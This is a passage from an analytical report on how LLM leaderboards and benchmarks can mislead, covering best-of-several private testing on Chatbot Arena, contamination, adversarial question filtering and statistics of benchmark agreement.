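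These percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because most of the model sets contained only three to five models, and larger sets met the conditions less often. Adding a new model still can't reverse the majority result between A and B, but it can complete a cycle that leaves no consistent ranking of the whole set. The proofs also apply to each dataset separately and don't cover combining the datasets into one leaderboard.

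When a cycle appears, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats every other and, if none does, publishing a shortlist in which each model beats every model outside it. On 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, majority voting ranked the models consistently on 40. One model beat all the others on another 21, and the shortlist was smaller than the full set on 18 of the remaining 19. A buyer might well find a shortlist as useful as a ranking.

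*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* gives a reason to keep mean win rate despite its faults. It considers a developer that cheats by training a model on some of the test data, and calculates how many tasks the developer would need to include to reach first place. The figures below are medians across the models on two benchmarks:

| Method | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
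|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority voting | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean scores are easy to manipulate because a few huge gains can raise them a lot. Raising a model's score on one of MMLU's 57 subjects from 30% to 100% adds 1.2 points to its overall mean. Under mean win rate, the same improvement can at most move the model past its rivals in that subject.

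The advantage is smaller for models already close to the top, which are the most likely to win by cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer under mean scores, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under majority voting. The calculation assumes that cheating produces a perfect score on the chosen tasks and has no effect on the others, which favors the cheater. It also holds the set of rival models fixed, so it excludes the other way to manipulate mean win rate, which is to enter extra models.

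## Private testing, best-of-several scores and retired models

A developer can also test extra models in private and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. Their audit covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and draws on about 2 million "battles", or votes between two models. They also criticise how often Arena showed each model to voters and how it retired old ones.

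Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. A ninth worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses Cohere's entries and explains that the study began when Cohere noticed that one of its open-weight models seldom appeared in battles. The Cohere connection is a good reason to check the authors' interpretations, but it also gave them evidence that outsiders lacked, including the prompts Arena had sent to Cohere's models. The organisers had a reputation to protect, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the charges.

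### How picking the best score inflates it

Arena converts Bradley-Terry ratings into points on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote between two models. A model with a 20-point lead is expected to win only 53% of the votes.

A model's measured score differs from its true score because it rests on a limited number of votes. For opponents of about equal strength, Singh and colleagues put the standard deviation of this noise, roughly its typical size, at

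noise = 347 / √(number of votes)

That is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

Take two identical copies of a model, each with 10 points of noise. Their measured scores will differ by about 11 points on average, purely by chance. The midpoint between them is correct on average, so the higher score is about 6 points too high and the lower one about 6 points too low. A developer that publishes only the higher score gains 6 points for nothing. For N identical copies,

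expected inflation = noise × m(N)

where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Variants tested | m(N) | Inflation with 10 points of noise | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few copies. In the third column, going from one copy to ten adds 15 points, and going from ten to 27 adds only about 5 more.

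The two sides hardly disagree about how much picking the best of several scores raises the result. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues got 17.7 for the same case, but their approximation, noise × √(2 ln N), overestimates the gain when the number of tests, N, is this small. The exact average under their assumptions is 14.

The table assumes that each variant's noise is independent of the others'. This is roughly true on Arena, where different visitors judge each variant using different prompts. On a fixed test, related variants tend to get the same questions wrong, so testing more of them inflates the best score less than it would if their noise were independent. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent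 ones, depending on how closely their scores move together. With that correction, the lead a model needs for statistical significance at the 5% level rises from about 1.6 standard errors to between 2.3 and 2.8.

Nobody outside the company can measure how similar a set of hidden variants is, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand under a range of assumptions. They applied this to 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to show that the higher model was better, even assuming no private testing. One of the other three leads was also too small once they allowed for three hidden variants. Hidden selection is therefore a secondary concern for most neighbours on that leaderboard, because their order was already uncertain without it.

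### Luck and real differences between variants

Variants of a new model usually differ in their training data or settings, and some really are better than others. Picking the highest scorer then tends to find a better model as well as a lucky score. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of s, and the noise has a standard deviation of e,

expected published score − average variant's true score = m(N) × √(s² + e²)

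A share s² / (s² + e²) of this lead is real, and the rest is luck. With 27 variants and 10 points of noise, it divides as follows:

| Spread of true scores (s) | Winner's published lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The luck shrinks as the variants become more different, because a large true advantage usually decides which one comes first.

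LMArena's main defence is that the bias fades as new visitors vote on the released model, which is correct for the last column. If a model was chosen on 3,000 votes and then receives another 3,000, and Arena counts them all equally, the luck in its score halves. Singh and colleagues answer that identical variants are unrealistic and that the gain never disappears when the variants differ, which is correct for the third column. But they call the whole gain "selection bias", which is misleading if the question is how good the released model is, because a large part of the gain may come from choosing a better variant.

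A developer that tests many variants and publishes the best can deserve a higher place for its model without being better at building models. Suppose developer A's variants have an average true score of 1200 and developer B's average 1220, with a spread of 20 and measurement noise of 10 for both. A tests 27 variants and publishes the one that scores highest, which will typically show 1245 and have a true score of 1236. B tests one and gets about 1220. A's model deserves its higher place, and a buyer who shares the voters' tastes should choose it. But B is better at building models, since it could have reached a true score of about 1256 with the same number of tests. Singh and colleagues simulated a similar reversal between a weaker family of models with private testing and a stronger one without it.

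### Meta's variants and Cohere's experiment

Arena did not include private battles in the data it released. To find them, Singh and colleagues ran a script on the site from January to March 2025. The script collected 5,864 battles and prompted the anonymous models for their identities. When a model's responses repeatedly identified it as Llama, trained by Meta, the researchers attributed it to Meta. This method identified 64 private models from ten developers and left another 14 unidentified.

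The method can fail. Some of the organisers' own experimental systems pass prompts on to other companies' models, and their output identified them as ChatGPT. The auditors had to use the systems' names to attribute them instead.

The script found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images, making 43 in all. No private variant came from an academic lab. Singh and colleagues write that Meta tested all 27 in March alone, although their table of battles records two of them in February. The period ended shortly before Meta released Llama 4, so Meta's count may look unusually high partly because its rivals were between launches.

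The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not name the company but adds that the company published one model after the 27 private tests, and that this model ranked second. The model Meta entered was not the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the organisers called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and complained that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the downloadable version separately.

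This case weakens another part of LMArena's defence, that private testing is good because it helps developers find their best models. The public benefits from that only if the developer releases the winning model.

Since the auditors could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, they ran an experiment with Cohere's models. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that they were the same. They also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. The uncertainty is given as the distance from the score to each end of its interval:

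| Model | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 17 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different versions | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 38 | 9 |

LMArena objected that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so chance could explain the difference in their scores. (It gave slightly different figures, 1069 and 1054.) This is true but does not answer the complaint, which is that a developer allowed to choose between two noisy scores can publish whichever came out higher by chance. Here the higher-scoring copy ranked four models higher.

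If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical copies could easily score 17 points apart, since their scores would differ by about 12 points on average. The gap of 38 is about 2.2 times its standard error, which suggests a real difference between the larger versions without proving one. Two pairs of models are far too few to estimate how much developers gain from private testing in general.

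Singh and colleagues estimated the gain with a simulation, but their paper gives two different figures. In the latest version, from May 2025, the main text and appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants. A summary box still gives the earlier figure of about 100 points for ten variants, which the 50-point figure should replace.

LMArena objected to the 100-point claim because the authors had chosen the spread of scores themselves. That objection is sound, and it also applies to the new 50-point figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a combined spread of about 27 points (50 / 1.87), and a gain of 100 from ten would have required 65. The 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B versions makes 27 look plausible, but one pair is not enough to confirm it. With a spread of 27 and 3,000 votes per variant, only about 3 of the 50 points would be due to luck.

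The two sides also disagree about who could test models privately. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Cohere learned of the practice when it contacted the organisers in November 2024. LMArena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

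The counts cannot show whether other developers were refused, never asked or did not know they could. But LMArena promised that its next policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the published rules had not made this clear. Unclear rules would have helped companies already in close contact with the organisers.

### Unequal exposure to voters

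Arena decides which two models each visitor sees. One of Google's private models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview each appeared in about 34% of the battles that the script collected on that model's busiest day. The only model in the sample from Reka, a small company, never appeared in more than 3.3% of a day's battles.

These figures are each developer's highest for any model on any day, so chance can inflate them, as it can a best-of-27 score. Google had 25 models in the sample, which gave it many more chances than Reka of an unusually high figure. With 100 to 200 battles collected on most days, chance might turn a true rate of 5% into 10% but could not plausibly produce 34%.

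LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, because visitors prefer good answers. It also gave new models extra battles so that their ratings would settle quickly. In the policy LMArena (2025) published that May, a new model had five times the sampling weight of an ordinary released one until it had 3,000 votes. At those weights, voters would have seen 27 new variants as often, in total, as 135 ordinary models.

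Under the Bradley-Terry method, extra battles help estimate a model's score more precisely but do not by themselves raise its expected score. They also give more data to a company that runs its own model, because it receives every prompt that Arena sends to the model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask for 20% of the data involving their models.

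Closed models received an estimated 61.4% of all the data, with 20.4% going to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. The 83 open-weight models received 29.7%. The other 41 models, which the auditors class as fully open-source because their licences are more permissive, received 8.9%. LMArena accused the auditors of understating the open models' share, which it put at 40.9%. The difference is mostly due to how "open" is defined, since the audit's two open groups together received 38.6%.

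Part of the imbalance also comes from the number of models. If the remaining 119 models were closed, the average closed model got about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one. This gap is much smaller than the totals for OpenAI and Google suggest.

To test whether such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the amount of training fixed and varied how much of the material came from Arena. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, using GPT-4o as the judge:

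| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on general knowledge did not improve. LMArena pointed out that the win rate came from a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so it did not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. "The Leaderboard Illusion" had defended this substitute by noting that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena's own prompts, because the training might raise the AI judge's ratings more than people's.

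Still, one month's data probably do help with the next month's prompts. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January. The experiment is decent evidence that a small model can learn to do well on Arena-like prompts without getting better elsewhere. We can't tell from it how many points any company gained, or whether a large model that was better trained to begin with would benefit as much.

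### What happens when models retire

Arena also retires models, meaning visitors no longer see them in battles. This is reasonable because a developer may withdraw a model from sale, and votes on old models leave fewer for new ones.

Singh and colleagues count 205 of the 243 models as "silently deprecated", meaning that they averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The official list of retired models has 47. The 205 appears to include models that Arena had announced as retired. In the appendix, Singh and colleagues report about 107 silent retirements among open models. Elsewhere they say open models make up 64% of all silent retirements, which implies a total of about 170, still several times the official number.

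The appendix also shows which groups were affected. The figures are shares of each group's models, and those marked with an asterisk follow by subtraction:

| Group | Retired in total | Officially listed | Silently retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 80% | 30% | 50%* |
| Open-weight | 89% | 2.4% | 86.6% |
| Fully open-source | 87.8% | 0%* | 87.8% |

(The paper's main text has the totals for the two open groups the other way round, but these are the ones that add up.)

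Open models were only slightly more likely to be retired than closed ones, but Arena announced more than a third of the retirements among closed models and almost none among open ones. In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

Retiring a model can affect the ratings of those that remain, because Bradley-Terry ratings link models through chains of shared opponents. These links are reliable only if old results still reflect the models' strengths on the prompts voters now use.

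In one of the audit's simulations, model B won 90% of its battles against model D on one kind of task and 20% on another. Voters mostly submitted the first kind at first and later shifted to the second. If D is retired before the shift, B's win rate against it stays close to 90%, and a 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of 382 points on Arena's scale. With equal numbers of both tasks, B would have won 55% and led by 35 points. In the simulation, retiring D lowered A and D in the ranking and raised B and C, although A, B and C all remained available for battles.

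Those win rates are invented, so they are little use for estimating the size of the effect on Arena. The tasks on Arena did change, though. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would have had little chance to show it.

The voters' tasks have kept changing since the audit. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began in May 2026 to count votes from battles that start partway through a visitor's conversation with a model. These battles involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, and models retired in 2025 have no votes from them.

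Retiring models can also leave two groups of models with no chain of battles connecting them. Even when all the models are connected, their ratings are finite only if, for every way of dividing them into two groups, some model in each group has beaten a model in the other. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, the rating method recovered the true order when every pair could meet, but put four of the seven models in the wrong places when only certain pairs could.

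Singh and colleagues show that retiring many models could break the links between model generations, but they do not show that this had happened on Arena. Arena still counts old battles against retired models, which preserves the links, but some of these results may come from tasks that voters no longer set.

### What Arena has changed since the audit

The auditors made five main recommendations. By late October 2026, Arena had adopted one of them fully, as a comparison with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, shows:

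| Recommendation | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested and allow no withdrawals | Not adopted for unreleased models |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings fastest | Partly adopted, by a different method |
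| Publish a full list of retired models | Adopted, for models retired from battles |

Arena still lets developers test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints", and withdraw a variant before its rating settles. It gives them the results privately. Developers can't stop the test of a model that is already public, and Arena will publish that model's score, good or bad.

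Arena now labels scores that come from private tests instead of limiting the tests. In May 2025 it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model that it had tested anonymously before release. The new rule covers more models, but the tag stays until there are "enough fresh votes", and the policy doesn't specify how many that is.

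Readers can see from the label that luck may have raised a score, but the score itself is not corrected. Arena can share a private result after as few as 1,000 votes, though it usually waits for more. At 1,000 votes the noise is about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would score 22 points too high on average. Limiting developers to three variants at a time would not have solved this either, because the best of three identical variants would still score 9 points too high on average, and a developer could test another three the following week.

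A simpler remedy would be to choose a model using one set of votes and rate it using only later ones, which removes the luck. Arena could do this, since in July 2026 it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from 1 July onwards, although it gave no reason in the changelog.

Arena did not adopt the sampling rule the auditors preferred, which favours pairs of models whose results are least certain. Its own organisers had proposed that rule in an earlier paper. Since July 2025 it has instead given less weight to battles between models that appear often. According to its policy, the resulting scores are unbiased however often each model appears. That is reasonable for models that face the same kinds of prompts, but no weighting can supply a retired model's missing votes on new tasks. Under the policy, public models now have a "typically uniform" chance of appearing,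 with adjustments. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so unreleased models may appear in up to 80%.

Since June 2025, Arena has published a list of models retired from battles, but its criteria for retiring them have loosened. The May 2025 policy allowed retirement only after 3,000 votes and under stated conditions. The current policy reserves a general right to retire models and gives example reasons, such as a newer version or cheaper and better rivals. It does not mention balance between open and closed models.

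Some of the changes address the Llama 4 problem more directly than the five recommendations did. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the entry if the two turn out to differ. Arena's April 2026 policy let developers choose a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for a public model under test, but the current text omits that permission.

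The policy does not require Arena or the developer to publish the number of variants tested. A reader who sees the "preliminary" tag knows that the model was tested privately, but not whether it was the only variant or the best of 27.

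## The models used to build and validate a test

Test makers usually run some models on a test before using it to rank others. They do this to discard easy questions, find wrong answer keys, and check that the finished test ranks models much as older tests do. Each step needs its own set of models, and the choice of models can affect scores for years.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

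Adversarial filtering means running candidate questions through one or more models and keeping those the models get wrong. It is an easy way to make a test harder when the best models score above 90% on existing ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) screened its questions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. A short-answer question passed only if every model that screened it got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers, and the public test has 2,500.

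A small example shows what this does to the screening models. Models A and B each solve 60 of 100 candidate questions:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A fails | 15 | 25 | 40 |

If the test maker filters with A, only the 40 questions that A failed remain. A scores 0 on them and B scores 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. If the maker filters with B, the scores are reversed. The models are equally able, but the one not used for filtering leads by 37.5 percentage points.

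B's score also fell, from 60% to 37.5%, because questions that A fails tend to be hard for B too. That drop reflects real difficulty. The remaining gap between B and A comes from questions that A got wrong and B got right. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, B would have kept its 60%, and the filter would have made the test harder only for A. If they had failed exactly the same questions, both would have scored 0%.

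Some of A's errors happen by chance and disappear when A takes the test again. OpenAI's o1 had failed nearly every question in Humanity's Last Exam during screening, yet it scored 8.0% on the finished test. Phan and colleagues attribute such scores to randomness in the models' answers.

Other errors come from a model's lasting quirks. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 models on a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. On one task, two versions of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 of 250 questions right, but one did better when the correct answer was option A and the other when it was option C. A filter built with one of these models would tend to keep questions with a particular answer letter, even though the letter has nothing to do with how hard a question is.

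### Panels that vote

Many recent benchmarks use a panel of models instead of a single one. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that under such a rule, a model on the panel can never score higher than it would if an outside model replaced it on the panel.

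The proof depends on the few questions where one vote matters. Suppose four of the other seven panel members solve a question. If the eighth model also solves it, the count reaches five and the question goes. If the eighth model fails, the question stays. Whenever its vote is decisive, then, the model either loses a question it can answer or gains one it can't. Its total loss is

loss = [e × s + l × (1 − s)] / n

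Here n is the number of questions kept when the model votes, and s is the score it would have had if the outsider had voted instead. Compared with the outsider's vote, the model's vote keeps e extra questions, all of which the model fails, and removes l questions, all of which it solves. With n = 100, e = l = 10 and s = 45%, the loss is 10 points and the model scores 35%. No term in the formula can be negative, so the loss can't be either. The proof assumes that the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

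Li measured the loss in practice by drawing random panels from archived results. Members of eight-model panels lost an average of 4.07 points on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and 6.48 on MMLU. Each vote counts for less in a larger panel, so the average loss fell to 0.39 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and to 1.03 with 64 on MMLU.

About a third of the loss on BigCodeBench did not depend on the particular answers used in the vote. Li had panels vote on answers to one style of prompt, then scored the same models on another style. The loss on the second style was 31% to 34% as large as on the answers used in the vote, so rerunning a panel member would probably reduce its handicap without removing it.

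Another problem with the actual MMLU-Pro panel was that four of its eight models were Meta's Llama 2 models. A question was removed only if at least five models answered it correctly, so a question that all four Llama 2 models got wrong was kept even if the other four all got it right.

Li compared models' results on all of MMLU with their results on the questions that MMLU-Pro retained. Archived results were available for five of the eight models on the panel. On the retained questions, these five scored an average of 1.68 points lower than outside models with similar overall accuracy. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower, while Yi-6B scored 1.06 points higher.

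Models built on Llama-2-7b did far worse, although their own answers were not used in the filter. Li paired these models with unrelated ones, and 315 of the 770 pairs changed order between the full test and the retained questions. In random subsets matched for subject, estimated difficulty and answer letter, only 34 to 44 pairs changed order. MMLU-Pro also went through a later review, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

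Li found that the rankings of stronger models unrelated to the panel changed little. Of the 241 pairs in which both models scored at least 30% on the retained questions, 3 changed order, about as many as in the matched subsets. BigCodeBench-Hard, a 148-task subset that also uses a panel rule, reordered models no more than random subsets of the same size did. A panel filter most harms models related to the panel and models that score close to chance.

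### An earlier warning about fairness

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, had found similar problems with single-model filters. They used 18 language models, tiny by current standards, and four sets of questions about language and common sense. Using each model in turn as the filter, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that these classifiers got right, and tested all 18 models on the rest.

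Filtering with stronger models produced tests that were harder for every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and none rose. The other models also changed places, but their scores after filtering were so close that chance could have caused much of this.

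Phang and colleagues also examined ANLI, a test for which people had written questions to fool a particular model. In the later rounds that model was RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on the questions from those rounds. A model that can't answer a question can still guess, so difficulty alone would leave its score near chance. The lower score suggests that the questions target RoBERTa-Large's particular mistakes.

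The filtered tests also had more questions on which human annotators disagreed about the answer. This is a general weakness of adversarial filtering, since a model will usually be marked wrong on a question if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the screening models solve 80% of the other 950, which removes them from the test. If all 50 faulty questions survive, they make up 50 of the remaining 240, so filtering has raised their share from 5% to 21%.

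Humanity's Last Exam seems to have many doubtful answers. Its makers estimate that experts disagree with the answer to 15.4% of the public questions, even after several rounds of corrections. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the physics questions closely and found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. We can't tell from these figures how much of the problem comes from filtering, because nobody has published the error rate among the questions the screening models solved.

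### What benchmark makers say and do about it

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low scores on their test are "partially by design" and warn that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress. They also chose not to remove every question that a model later got right, which would have made the filter harsher. They reply to concerns about disputed answers that a single reviewer is too quick to find fault. In biology, chemistry and health, the disagreement rate was 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, and 18% after review by several experts and a rebuttal from the question's author.

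After the release, the HLE team paid people to report errors, had students work through a sample of questions, and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep correcting and extending. None of these steps removes the screening models' disadvantage. The main results table includes four screening models, which average about 5%, and four others, which average about 8%, but does not mark which are which. Some of the others were newer and stronger, so the filter may explain little of the difference.

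One could also reply that errors peculiar to one family of models are rare. In a pool of 30 models, *RankLLM* (2026) found only 246 of 35,550 questions (0.69%) on which a single family accounted for more than 90% of the weighted failures, and none of these were among the 1,000 hardest. This is reassuring for large, mixed pools, but less so for a panel in which one family has half the votes. The 90% cut-off also leaves out milder family effects.

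Some benchmark developers test their own question filter for bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared models from the five families that had filtered its questions with three models from other families. It attributes the differences between the two groups to ability, since the filtering families included strong ones such as Claude and GPT. Comparing averages doesn't separate ability from the effect of filtering very well, so the study also subtracted each model's average score and each question's average score before looking for bias.

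Li recommends that test makers publish which models are on the panel, which families they belong to, and the voting rule, including how it treats ties. Makers should also report results for panel models and others in the same families separately. A stricter design, which Li credits to Zheng and Yang, selects questions using models from one half of the developers and scores only models from the other half. No model then helps to choose the questions it is scored on, though a developer in one half may have built its model on a base model from the other.

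The screening handicap in Humanity's Last Exam probably matters little when comparing today's leading models, since all six screening models date from 2024 and are no longer competitive. The exam's faulty answers matter more as scores rise, because a model that answers every question correctly would still lose marks on them.

### Using a panel to find faulty questions

Models' answers can also reveal a wrong answer key. On a sound question, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often, the key may be wrong.

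Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. They fitted a curve to each question, using a joint fit of ability and difficulty like the one behind Epoch AI's index but with two more parameters:

P(the model matches the key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

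Here θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a the slope. The value c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If d = 0 fits better, more able models are less likely to match the key, and the method flags the question.

It flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. One flagged question is a request for advice on business etiquette in Japan, and the answer its key marks as best includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key, not counting those that were merely ambiguous.

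These percentages rely on the judgement of GPT-5.4, which weighed several strong models' opinions of each answer. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel did not change the success rate, but GPT-5.4 could still share mistakes with the other strong models. If most strong models choose the same plausible wrong answer, the method will flag a sound question. The method therefore produces a list of questions for people to check.

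The size of the panel matters a good deal. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with fewer models, keeping the same range of ability:

| Models in the panel | Wrong keys among the 100 most suspicious questions |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98.0% |
| 57 | 97.0% |
| 29 | 90.0% |
| 15 | 85.2% |
| 7 | 71.0% |

### Why related models are not independent evidence

A panel of models can provide less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose five models all choose the same answer, which differs from the answer key, and each has a 20% chance of making that mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five make it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five are light modifications of one base model and always err together, the chance is 1 in 5. For models that share training data, a base model or a training recipe, the chance is somewhere in between.

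A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If n models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, after allowing for ability and difficulty, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Eight models with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Even at ρ = 0.05, 114 models are worth only about 17.

To limit this problem, Land and Bikel chose their models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. The highest correlation was 0.78, and they acknowledge that the panel still amounts to fewer than 114 independent models.

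Comparing models' answers is better than allowing only one model per family, because models in the same family can differ in useful ways. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* gives the example of OpenBuddy and Smaug, which are both based on Llama-3-70B. Their total scores on BIG-Bench Hard differ by only 7 out of 5,761 questions, but one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at a type of logical deduction.

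How closely models are related also affects margins of error. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested 53 models from 31 families. To estimate the uncertainty in its correlations, it resampled whole families, so that five similar models from one developer did not count as five separate pieces of evidence.

### Checking a new test against older ones

Makers often validate a test by showing that it ranks models much as trusted tests do. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call this benchmark agreement testing and examine it with more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. The results date from January 2024 or earlier, but the statistical problem they found is still relevant.

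Kendall's τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a set of questions marked by an AI judge, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were included. At 0.65 the two tests put about 82% of model pairs in the same order, and at 0.99 nearly all of them. A test maker could truthfully report either figure. With only a few models, the standard deviation of τ across random selections approached 0.25.

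Agreement between benchmarks was also lower among models of similar strength. Perlitz and colleagues found consistently lower correlations for groups of models ranked close together than for random selections of models. Different benchmarks almost never ranked the top three models in the same order.

They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range, and combining several older benchmarks into one reference. These changes, along with a better way of deciding what counts as high agreement, cut the standard deviation of their results from 0.31 to 0.10. They also advise reporting agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, because someone choosing between the best models has little use for a figure that mostly reflects the gap between strong and weak ones. The study of European languages mentioned earlier used five models, half the recommended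 minimum.

Epoch AI found a median Spearman rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its collection, which it counts as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories, though its methods note swaps these two figures. Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's τ for the same data. If scores follow a normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.73 corresponds to a τ of about 0.54, which is below the range for Arena and MT-Bench.

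In Epoch AI's analysis, two benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, and the shared models differ from pair to pair. Epoch AI warns that the range of models makes a substantial difference. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from another benchmark's.

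*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* avoided the changing sets of models by testing the same 53 models on all 56 benchmarks, and analysed 48 of those benchmarks. Tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as two tests of the same capability. Safety tests agreed much less. Two tests of refusal, or two tests of bias, sometimes had a correlation near or below zero.

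Capability tests will tend to agree on models that range as widely in size as this study's, because the largest ones are better at nearly everything. The study acknowledges that it did not remove this general factor. Results were similar when it analyzed models released before and after October 2024 separately, but each group may still contain both weak and strong models. The weak agreement among safety tests is more informative, since it appeared despite this wide range. It doesn't prove that the tests are badly made, because "bias" may cover several different things.

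The way tests are marked can also make their results agree. In the same study, tests marked by an AI judge tended to agree with each other whether or not they were about the same concept.

### When the models are all close together

Range restriction is the statistical name for what happens to a correlation when the cases cover a narrower range. If r is the correlation over all models, and u is the spread of ability in the narrower group divided by the spread among all models, the expected correlation in the narrower group is

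r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

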